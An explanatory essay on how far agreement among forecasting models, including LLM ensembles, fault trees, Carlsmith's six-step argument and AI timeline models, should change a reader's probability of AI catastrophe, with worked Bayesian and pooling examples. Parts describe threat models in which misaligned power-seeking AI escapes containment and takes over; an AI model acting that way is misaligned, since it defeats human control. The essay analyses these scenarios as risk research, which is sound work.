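# Does agreement among forecasting models count as evidence about AI catastrophe?

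## What it means to update on agreement among forecasts

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has never caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases, so people who want a number use forecasts from human experts and from models. Researchers build quantitative models of how AI development might go, and they also ask large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, directly. Sometimes the models agree. Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar situation in climate research, where many simulations agree. They draw on Bayesian confirmation theory, the study of how evidence should change degrees of belief.

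Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 10%. She then learns that researchers ran twenty forecasting models and all of them pointed to catastrophe. Should she change her estimate, and by how much?

If twenty models forecast an AI catastrophe, how much their agreement should raise our probability of one depends on why they agree, not just on how many there are. If they are near-copies of one another, the other nineteen add almost nothing to the first. If they would have given the same forecast in a world where everything turns out fine, even the first adds nothing.

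### Ensembles and agreement

An ensemble is a set of models applied to the same question. An LLM ensemble consists of large language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them, from 33 developers, for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10.0%. A structural ensemble consists of quantitative models in which researchers use equations to calculate a result from assumptions about some part of the world. Climate models, for example, each represent physical processes and estimate a quantity such as how much the planet warms when atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles.

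*Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, by Dethier, adopts a definition of agreement from Wendy Parker, a philosopher who writes on climate modelling. A model indicates that a hypothesis is true if the hypothesis must be true whenever the model's output is correct. An ensemble agrees on a hypothesis when every model in it indicates that the hypothesis is true. Parker's example is the hypothesis that temperature will rise by between 1 and 1.5°C. If every simulation gives a rise between 1.2 and 1.4°C, the ensemble agrees, even if no two simulations give the same figure.

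Applying the definition to AI requires care because not every forecast entails an outcome. A simulation that ends with humans permanently shut out of decisions about their future entails an existential catastrophe, as does an LLM's flat "yes" when asked whether one will happen. A stated probability of 10% entails neither catastrophe nor its absence. The models in Kauk's ensemble agree in a looser sense, in that their probabilities are nearly the same. Reporting that 241 models "agree on AI catastrophe" is misleading because it confuses the two senses, and the typical answer implies a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens.

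The reader's twenty models agree in Parker's sense. Dethier points out that this kind of agreement is appealing partly because anyone can check for it by looking at the outputs, much as a court can check whether witnesses tell the same story. Working out how much evidence the outputs provide about the truth is much harder.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, here 10% for catastrophe. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability she gives the hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. In everyday speech "likelihood" and "probability" are synonyms, which makes it easy to confuse the probability that all twenty models would point to catastrophe if one is coming with the probability that one is coming now that all twenty point to it. Bayes'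 rule uses the first probability to calculate the second.

Write C for catastrophe, N for no catastrophe and E for the evidence that the models agree on C. In odds form the rule is:

P(C | E) / P(N | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | N)] × [P(C) / P(N)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left side of the formula is the posterior odds. The right side is the likelihood ratio, in brackets, multiplied by the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* derives the formula by writing Bayes' theorem once for each of two rival hypotheses and dividing one line by the other. The division removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is usually hard and sometimes impossible to assess. It also isolates what the evidence contributes, because E affects the odds of C against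 N only through the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the reader starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe, which is odds of 1:9. She judges that all twenty models would agree on catastrophe with probability 60% if one is coming and 30% if none is. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her odds become 2:9 and her posterior is 2/11, or about 18%. Likelihoods of 6% and 3% would give the same posterior, because only their ratio matters. If she thinks agreement is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 1:9, however many models there are and however firm their outputs. She would reach even odds only if agreement were nine times as probable given catastrophe as given none.

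The ratio can also fall below 1. Suppose models converge on alarming results mainly in societies that take the danger seriously and act on it. Such agreement would then be more common where no catastrophe follows, and a ratio of one half would lower the reader's odds to 1:18, or about 5%. There is no particular reason to think the world works like this, but the example shows that the direction of the update, as well as its size, depends on the likelihoods and cannot be determined from the models' outputs alone.

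Her prior need not be exact either. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows for people who can only give a range for how plausible one hypothesis is compared with another. Someone whose range is 5% to 20% has prior odds between 1:19 and 1:4. Multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio of 2 raises her range to roughly 10% to 33%.

This arithmetic doesn't supply the likelihood ratio, which depends on what the evidence is. In Dethier's setup, the evidence is that each model gave a particular output, not that the output is true. Broadly, the outputs agree either because the models track the truth or because they share an error. The ratio therefore also depends on how the models are related. If two models are identical, the output of the first makes the output of the second certain, so the second doesn't change the ratio, and twenty identical models provide only as much evidence as one.

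A future catastrophe cannot affect a model's output today, so if agreement is more probable given C than given N, some present fact must link the two. That fact might be the difficulty of controlling very capable AI systems. It would have to make catastrophe more probable and also affect the models' data or assumptions. A reader who cannot name a plausible fact that does both has little reason to use a likelihood ratio far from 1.

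### Pooling and updating

Updating on forecasts means changing one's own probability by Bayes' rule after learning the models' outputs. It differs from pooling, which combines several stated probabilities into one by a rule such as the mean or the median. Kauk's 10.0% is a pooled figure. It summarizes the forecasts but doesn't settle what one can infer about the world from the fact that the models made them.

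Averaging forecasts and updating on them can give very different results, even with only two analysts. Suppose each analyst states a 10% chance of catastrophe. Any ordinary average of their forecasts is 10%. Now suppose that both began at 1% and that each rose to 10% after studying a separate body of evidence. Each analyst's odds went from 1:99 to 1:9, so each body of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 11. If the two bodies of evidence are independent given catastrophe and also given no catastrophe, a third person who starts at 1% and trusts both analysts should multiply her odds by 11 twice. That takes her from 1:99 to 11:9, which is 55%.

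Suppose instead that the analysts read the same papers. The factor of 11 then counts once, and the third person ends at 10%. Or suppose that both analysts began at 50% and came down to 10% on separate evidence. Each then has evidence worth a factor of one ninth, and a third person who also starts at 50% ends at odds of 1:81, a little over 1%. In all three cases, both analysts state 10% and the pooled figure is 10%, but the justified conclusions range from about 1% to 55%.

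The stories differ in the evidence behind the forecasts and in how much of it the forecasters share, and a bare probability includes neither. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) starts from the observation that people often learn one another's opinions without hearing the reasons for them. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) propose rules for adjusting one's credences, or degrees of belief, in that situation. Their rules give the same result as Bayesian updating when the likelihoods take a particular simple form. A convenient rule can therefore replace the full calculation, but anyone who uses it is making an assumption about likelihoods, knowingly or not.

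If our reader's estimate is 10% and an ensemble's median is also 10%, she can't tell from the match alone whether to keep her estimate or become more confident in it. That depends on the reasons behind the LLMs' figures. If those reasons are new to her, she may have to revise her estimate a lot, up or down. If the figures rest on the same published arguments and surveys that led her to 10%, she should keep her estimate and be no more confident in it than before.

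### What "no catastrophe" contains

N, which we have so far treated as one hypothesis with one likelihood, is a large collection of futures with little in common. Catastrophe also covers several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides it into human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may still live in comfort but have no realistic way of regaining influence over where civilisation is heading. All three involve a permanent loss, whereas the futures in N share only the absence of such a loss. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) describes the denial of a theory as the disjunction of all its alternatives, which means that one or another of them is true.

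The distinctions that Sienicki and Sienicki draw help to identify several members of N. In one, very capable AI never arrives. In another, it arrives and people hand a great deal of work and authority over to it, but keep the power to overrule or replace it. In a third, there is a disaster, perhaps even on the scale of a civilisation, but humans recover with their agency intact. These futures don't all make agreement among forecasting models equally probable. If controlling advanced AI is very hard and people only just manage it, the models' forecasts might well look exactly as they would before a catastrophe. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, agreement on alarming forecasts would be more surprising.

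The likelihood of the evidence given N is therefore an average of the likelihoods in the separate futures, each weighted by its share of N. The reader's ratio of 2 depends on those shares. In a simplified case, N contains only two futures, a narrow escape and a harmless technology. The forecasts have a 60% chance of agreeing on catastrophe if either catastrophe or a narrow escape is coming, and a 15% chance if the technology is harmless. If a third of N is narrow escape and two thirds is harmless technology, the average is 30%. The ratio is then 2, and her probability of catastrophe rises to 18%, as before. If two thirds of N is narrow escape instead, the average is 45%, the ratio is 4/3, and her probability rises only to about 13%.

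Both calculations make the same assumptions about the models and start from her 10% prior. Two people can accept the same account of how forecasting models behave in every future on the list and still disagree about how much evidence the models' agreement provides, because they differ over what a good outcome would most probably look like. Dethier makes a related point with the notion of a contrast class, the set of rivals against which someone compares a hypothesis. Evidence can favour a hypothesis over one rival but not another. In the example, the agreement favours catastrophe over harmless technology by four to one but doesn't favour it over a narrow escape.

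Two futures are too few, and any longer list would also be incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to medicine, where doctors may not have identified every disorder that a patient could have. The statistician Leonard Savage said, in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard's 105th Birthday* (2020), that one can always complete such a list by adding "a catch-all 'something else'". This catchall is the hypothesis that none of the explicitly described alternatives is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, observe that standard Bayesian reasoning assumes the correct hypothesis is already among those under consideration. Their "open-minded Bayesianism" drops this assumption and includes a catchall. In the reader's problem, C covers every route to extinction or lost control, imagined or not, as long as she defines it by its outcome.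 The catchall is then the undescribed part of N, meaning all the ways of avoiding an existential catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

The reader can still compare specific hypotheses without the catchall. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* works through a murder case in which the starting odds on Reverend Green, Mrs. White and Colonel Mustard are 20:2:1. The relative likelihoods of the murder weapon, given each suspect's guilt, are 2:3:1. Multiplying term by term gives 40:6:1, so Green is now forty times as likely as Mustard to be the culprit. That ratio holds however the remaining 8% of the starting probability is divided among other suspects. In the same way, the reader can compare catastrophe with harmless technology or with a narrow escape.

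Her 10%, though, compares catastrophe with everything else that could happen. To revise it she needs P(E | N), which is an average over all those other futures, including some she can't describe. She would have to estimate how probable it is that twenty models would agree on catastrophe if what is really coming is something nobody has thought of. Savage conceded that a probability of this sort is likely to be "particularly vague". George Barnard, the statistician he was answering, was harsher. He asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know.

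### Four positions on the likelihood ratio

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to put into it. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, concludes that agreement among today's climate models does not justify a significant increase in confidence. By the same reasoning, agreement among closely related AI forecasts would carry little weight. Dethier replies that agreement can confirm a hypothesis against its negation even when the models are closely related and badly flawed. Others doubt that the forecasts add any new evidence, and Kauk gives them a reason by saying that the LLMs' answers probably echo their training data, including published expert polls. If Barnard was right that the catchall has no definable likelihood, then P(E | N) has no definite value, and the reader cannot calculate exactly what her 10% should become.

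## What ensembles of models have said about AI catastrophe

The ensembles researchers have tested so far give less alarming results than the reader's twenty models. LLMs asked for the probability of a catastrophe mostly give answers between a few percent and about 16%. Structural models of catastrophe produce an estimate only after someone supplies the inputs, and structural models of when advanced AI will arrive have given dates centuries apart.

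### Two ensembles of language models

Kauk took the LLMs from OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers. Kauk downloaded its catalogue on 5 November 2026, then removed duplicates and models built for a specific purpose, such as coding, roleplay or translation, rather than for general conversation or reasoning. The next day, Kauk gave the remaining LLMs a single English prompt. Its question about extinction or permanent disempowerment came word for word from the October 2023 survey described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, so AI researchers have answered the same question. Each LLM had to give a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause and a justification of at most 150 words. None could search the web.

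Many LLMs can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much. Kauk queried every model five times at each reasoning setting it offers. The 3,330 calls cost about $35. After Kauk dropped models without valid answers or complete data, the 241 models remained, about seven per developer on average.

At their default settings, the LLMs had a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% of the LLMs fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the LLMs and 23.0 for the researchers.

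Averaging explains a small part of that gap. Each researcher answered once, whereas each LLM's figure is a mean over several runs, which reduces noise. According to Kauk's reliability analysis, only 54% of the variation among single answers reflects stable differences between models and settings. That implies single LLM answers would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. This is still only a quarter of the researchers' spread, so the LLMs' answers are much closer together than the researchers' answers.

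Newer models also agree more closely. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released from then on. The newer models didn't give higher estimates, although the upper ends of their intervals were higher. Kauk suggests that LLMs may be gaining some knowledge of what they can do, which would be a good reason for their estimates to converge. Kauk also considers that the models may increasingly share training data, including published estimates, and the methods developers use to shape their behaviour. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and without outcomes to check against, it can't measure whether the models' errors are also becoming more alike.

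More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) to 13.2% at $16, about twice the odds. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability, but the release dates are some evidence against the idea that more capable models give higher estimates. Newer LLMs are generally more capable than older ones at the same price, yet release date made no measurable difference to the estimate once Kauk adjusted for price.

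Extra reasoning barely changed the estimates either. It mainly widened the intervals by raising their upper bound, which was 2.7 points higher at maximum reasoning than at medium. LLMs from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than those from American developers, but a joint test of all developer regions did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Of the explanations, 18% contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "forecaster". Kauk takes this as a sign that the LLMs echo human opinion, but it is a crude count of how many relied on it, because an LLM can mention experts in passing or reproduce a poll's figure without mentioning the poll.

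The question about causes was narrower than the headline result suggests. Kauk asked what would most likely be the primary cause if the outcome occurred, and the LLMs had to pick exactly one of four options, which appeared in random order:

- malicious use, such as engineered pandemics or deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them
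- organizational failures, such as accidents, leaks and suppressed warnings
- rogue AI, which the prompt describes as the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans

At default settings, 88% of answers named rogue AI (loss of control), 10% named an AI race, 1% named organizational failures, and almost none named malicious use. There was no "other" option, so these percentages compare only the four listed causes. The answers also varied between runs, with all runs naming the same cause in only 72% of the combinations of model and setting.

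Kauk also lists the study's limits. It used one prompt in one language, default sampling settings and one platform, and the question may have been in the training data along with published answers to it. Kauk adds that model outputs are not beliefs. The single prompt matters most for anyone who wants to use the 10%, because nobody yet knows whether a differently worded question would produce the same figure.

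A second LLM ensemble is much smaller but puts more research into each answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, launched it in September 2026 as the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the models at launch as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute picks the models with the highest scores on an index of general capability and keeps one per model family. Every week, each model runs its own web searches, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

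On 10 September, the four models' median probability of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Given the 6% median, the other two forecasts must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, so three of the models were fairly close together and Opus 5 was well below them.

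AIRO's 12.3% and Kauk's 10.0% are similar figures for different questions. Kauk's question counts a peaceful and permanent loss of human control, which AIRO's does not. It also leaves out a disaster that kills a billion people but from which humanity recovers, which AIRO's includes, and it has no end date.

The institute takes such forecasts seriously mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, on its ForecastBench test in July 2026. This is good evidence about the kinds of questions that can be scored, but no question about a catastrophe by 2100 has been open long enough to score. The web searches also don't make the four models independent, since all four may find the same published polls.

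### Models that break catastrophe into steps

Structural models at least show where their answer comes from. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, a method engineers have also used to analyse nuclear plant safety. A fault tree starts from an outcome and works back to the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

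At the top of Barrett and Baum's tree is a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It requires six conditions, all joined by AND:

- superintelligence can arise from an AI that repeatedly improves itself
- humans build such a self-improving "seed" AI
- containment fails
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail
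- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on them

One would get a probability from this tree by estimating the chance of each condition given the ones before it and multiplying the six together. Further down, the tree splits some of the conditions into alternatives joined by OR. If the alternatives are independent, the chance that at least one happens is one minus the product of the chances that each doesn't. Barrett and Baum's variables are either true or false. They give no probability of catastrophe because they consider many of the inputs too uncertain to quantify without much more research. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still finds that methods for assigning probabilities to AI risk scenarios are limited.

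Barrett and Baum mark one gate in the tree "AND/OR?" because they don't know which type it should be. The gate combines the failure of safety measures built in before launch with the failure of measures taken while the AI improves itself. If either set is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, an unsafe result requires both to fail (AND). If safety needs both sets, one failure is enough (OR). With an independent 30% chance of failure for each set, the chance of an unsafe result is 9% with an AND gate and 51% with an OR gate. Two researchers who agree on every input could therefore get answers more than five times apart if they choose different gates.

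The tree also covers only superintelligence that comes from self-improvement. Barrett and Baum assume that an AI's ability to dominate the world isn't itself a catastrophe, though what it does with that power could be. Kauk's question counts permanent disempowerment, so even a completed tree would answer a narrower question. Within the tree's scope, Barrett and Baum add several catch-all boxes, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure", for possibilities they don't specify. Each box would need a probability before the tree could be used to calculate an overall one.

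In his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates the probability of six propositions, each conditional on those before it: (1) it becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic situation; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligning them with human intentions is hard; (4) misaligned systems do enormous damage once people deploy them; (5) the damage grows into a takeover; and (6) the takeover amounts to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying his estimates gives a probability of about 5% that all six are true.

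An interactive version of this argument, built in the modelling software Analytica, lets users enter their own six probabilities and compare the result with those of researchers who reviewed the report. The reviewers' median is 9.15%, though some of them rejected the six-step breakdown. One set of inputs in the model's walkthrough gives 0.37%. Multiplying six probabilities makes such gaps easy to produce, since six factors of 60% give just under 5% and six factors of 80% give 26%.

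*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which multiplies seven factors to forecast the arrival of very powerful AI, says that with this structure "small probabilities are nearly guaranteed". That is too strong, because the paper's own estimates for the same seven steps give about 41% for 2100, by which time the authors consider most of the steps far more likely. The factors must average about 52% to give a result of 1%, and about 88% to give 41%. Multiplication turns moderate doubt about each step into a small overall probability, but the doubt has to come from the forecaster's estimates.

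The interactive model also lets users say how unsure they are of each input, which can shift the result in a misleading way. Starting from Carlsmith's 5%, adding uncertainty lowers the median to about 0.75% while the mean barely changes. A two-step example shows why. If catastrophe requires both steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%, but the median is 9%. If survival instead requires two things to go right, with the same uncertainty about each, the chance of catastrophe is 99%, 91%, 91% or 19%, with a mean of 75% and a median of 91%. Uncertainty therefore lowers the median risk in the first case and raises it in the second, but it doesn't change the mean, which is the overall probability of catastrophe.

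The mean stays the same only if the inputs are independent. The interactive model assumes they are, but they probably aren't. Someone who is wrong about how hard alignment is may well be wrong about the chance of a takeover too. In the two-step example, if the two probabilities are always both high or both low, the mean rises from 25% to 41%.

Users also choose how much weight to give the six steps against broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of doom have come true. The six steps exclude disasters in which no AI seeks power, such as those caused by misuse or gradual social change. The model is useful for finding where two people disagree, but its output only recombines the opinions that go in. If twenty researchers each built such a model and used the same reviewers' estimates, their agreement would mostly reflect those estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are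 (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to all such figures because no validated model or method produced them. That is a fair description of the inputs here. The figures may still carry information, but they have no track record from which readers could estimate how often they would indicate catastrophe in a world where none is coming.

### Models of when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasts of AI timelines show more clearly how structural models behave as a group, because several of them give a number for roughly the same event. They estimate when transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on the economy and society, will exist, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. The research organization Epoch AI compared five such models using data from 2022 and filled in some of the figures itself.

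| Model | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Insights-based model | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI from the amount that nature used to produce intelligence. The estimates run from about 10^24 operations, based on what a human brain computes in a lifetime, to about 10^52, based on what evolution needed to produce that brain. The model then extrapolates hardware prices, spending and progress in algorithms to estimate when developers could afford that much computation.

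Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors leave out nearly all of this detail. He treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far and estimates the chance that the next one will succeed. Under Laplace's rule of succession, this chance is 1/(n + 2) after n failures. If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a trial, there have been 65 failures, and the chance for the following year is 1 in 67, or about 1.5%. Davidson considers the rule's assumption of a 50% chance of success on the first trial unreasonable for AI and uses a family of similar rules.

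Two of the five models imply that transformative AI is more likely than not by 2100, and three imply that it isn't. Some of the disagreement arises because, as Epoch warns, the models define their target differently. The whole brain emulation model, for example, forecasts when a detailed simulation of a human brain will be feasible, which isn't the same as transformative AI. Most of the rest comes from what each modeller counts as relevant evidence. Models that extrapolate computing trends give earlier dates than models based on long-run historical rates.

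In an argument like Carlsmith's, a timeline model can estimate only the first of the six factors. If we ignore differences in definition, replacing Davidson's 20% by 2100 with Cotra's 78% would make the final probability of catastrophe almost four times as large.

These models are now outdated, and the newer estimates come mostly from people's judgments. AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 researcher survey, ran another in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 2042 as the year by which researchers see an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. That year was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster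 expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), under a demanding definition, in 2047.

Recent forecasts are more alike than Epoch's five models were, but they still depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the date moved from 2042 to 2098, a bigger difference than most of those between forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

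### What human forecasters say

The most recent human forecasts of AI catastrophe come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the survey wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause one at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

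The experts also gave estimates for two scenarios. Their median for 2100 is 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first.

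AIRO's four LLMs give higher probabilities of catastrophe than the median expert, three times as high for 2050 and about two and a half times as high for 2100. Their figures are close to the experts' answers for the rapid-progress scenario (1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100). The LLMs' forecasts may be higher because they assume faster progress than the experts do, but the published medians aren't enough to tell.

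| Who answered | What counts as catastrophe | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 LLMs, November 2026 | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | 10.0% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | the same | no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | the same | no date | 10% |
| AIRO's four LLMs, September 2026 | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |
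| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | much the same as AIRO's | 2100 | 5% |

The forecasts depend heavily on how bad an event must be to count. The median expert on the panel also gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, but a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if developers and governments carry on as usual. The survey's examples of a catastrophic outcome include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so this 10% is hardly comparable to Kauk's.

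The researchers in the December 2024 survey answered the same question as Kauk's LLMs, and their median was also 10%, twice what it had been in 2023. Only about one in ten of those invited responded, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. The middle half of their answers therefore covers a range about twice as wide as the middle 90% of the LLMs' answers. The high answers pull the researchers' mean up to 18.3%, almost double the LLMs' 10%, so how closely the two groups agree depends on whether one uses the researchers' median or mean.

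## Turning many stated probabilities into one

A few high answers, like those in the survey of AI researchers, can raise the mean a lot but barely change the median. Anyone who pools forecasts has to decide how much weight to give them.

### Three pooling rules

Suppose four models put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Their arithmetic mean is the sum of the n probabilities divided by n:

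(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean here is 56% / 4, or 14%. The median is the middle value when the forecasts are in order. With an even number of forecasts, it is halfway between the middle two, so here it is (5% + 10%) / 2, or 7.5%.

To find the geometric mean of odds, one first turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

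G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = G / (1 + G)

The four odds are 1/99, 1/19, 1/9 and 2/3. The fourth root of their product is about 0.079, which is a probability of 7.3%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so people also call this rule "averaging log odds".

Changing one forecast at a time shows how the rules differ.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
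|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 40% | 14% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 10%, 40% | 13.8% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 90% | 26.5% | 7.5% | 13.2% |

The arithmetic mean barely moves when the lowest forecast falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, but a single high forecast can keep it well above zero. If one of ten forecasts is 90%, the mean can't be below 9%, whatever the other nine are. The geometric mean of odds responds to extreme forecasts in both directions, and a single forecast of 0% makes it zero.

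The arithmetic mean is right if one forecast is correct and each is equally likely to be that one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If she thinks one of them must be right and gives each an even chance, her probability is 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give her 3.2%. The arithmetic mean also works for a researcher who runs a model under several assumptions that can't all be true, as long as she weights each result by the probability of its assumption.

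The median makes sense when some of the answers may be junk, for example because people misread the question. But it uses only the order of the forecasts, so it throws away whatever a well-informed outlier knows.

The usual argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are pooled. Suppose new evidence doubles the odds of catastrophe in all four models' forecasts. The geometric mean of odds gives 13.7% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 21.7% if the forecasts are updated first and 24.6% if they are pooled first.

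But the geometric mean of odds has its own inconsistency. Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction 9% and permanent disempowerment 1%, and another gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9%. Both put the total at 10%. Pooling the totals gives 10%, but pooling each outcome separately gives about 3.1% for extinction and 3.1% for disempowerment, which add up to 6.1%. The arithmetic mean gives 5% for each and 10% overall. Someone who uses the geometric mean of odds can therefore lower the pooled risk just by dividing catastrophe into outcomes that forecasters disagree about.

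On questions with known answers, the geometric mean of odds has been slightly more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. Ville Satopää and colleagues found this in 2014 using forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. A later comparison used about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. With every forecaster counting equally, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the arithmetic mean 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved each rule's score by more than the gap between the best and worst rules. None of these questions resembles a catastrophe that might happen once, decades from now, so this small lead is weak evidence about which rule to use there.

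### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

In one well-known case, the choice of rule for combining probabilities changed the main estimate by a factor of six. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Its author, a health economist who posts as Froolow, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy whose own central estimate was 15%.

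Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, who gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's argument. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7%. Froolow then simulated 5,000 possible worlds, each time picking a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplying the six. The risk was below 3% in about half of the worlds and 50% or more in about 5%. The arithmetic mean of the risks was 9.65%, and the geometric mean was 1.6%.

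A commenter objected with a coin example. Someone flips a fair coin to choose between two others, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time, and then flips the chosen coin. The chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is about 10%. The same calculation also gives about 10% for tails, so the two probabilities add up to about 20% instead of 100%.

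Froolow replied that the essay had taken the geometric mean of odds, not probabilities, and then converted the result back to a probability. The text had called the figure only a "geometric mean", and Froolow corrected the wording. In the coin example, the geometric mean of odds gives 50% for heads and 50% for tails, so the objection does not apply to the essay's calculation.

The commenter then gave an example that also counts against taking the geometric mean of odds. You flip two coins and lose if either lands tails. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chances. Your probability of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you gain $5 per game on average, but you would refuse to play if you believed the 9%.

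Another commenter showed that the 1.6% conflicts with the essay's own results. The simulation put a 7.6% chance on worlds where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the total probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%.

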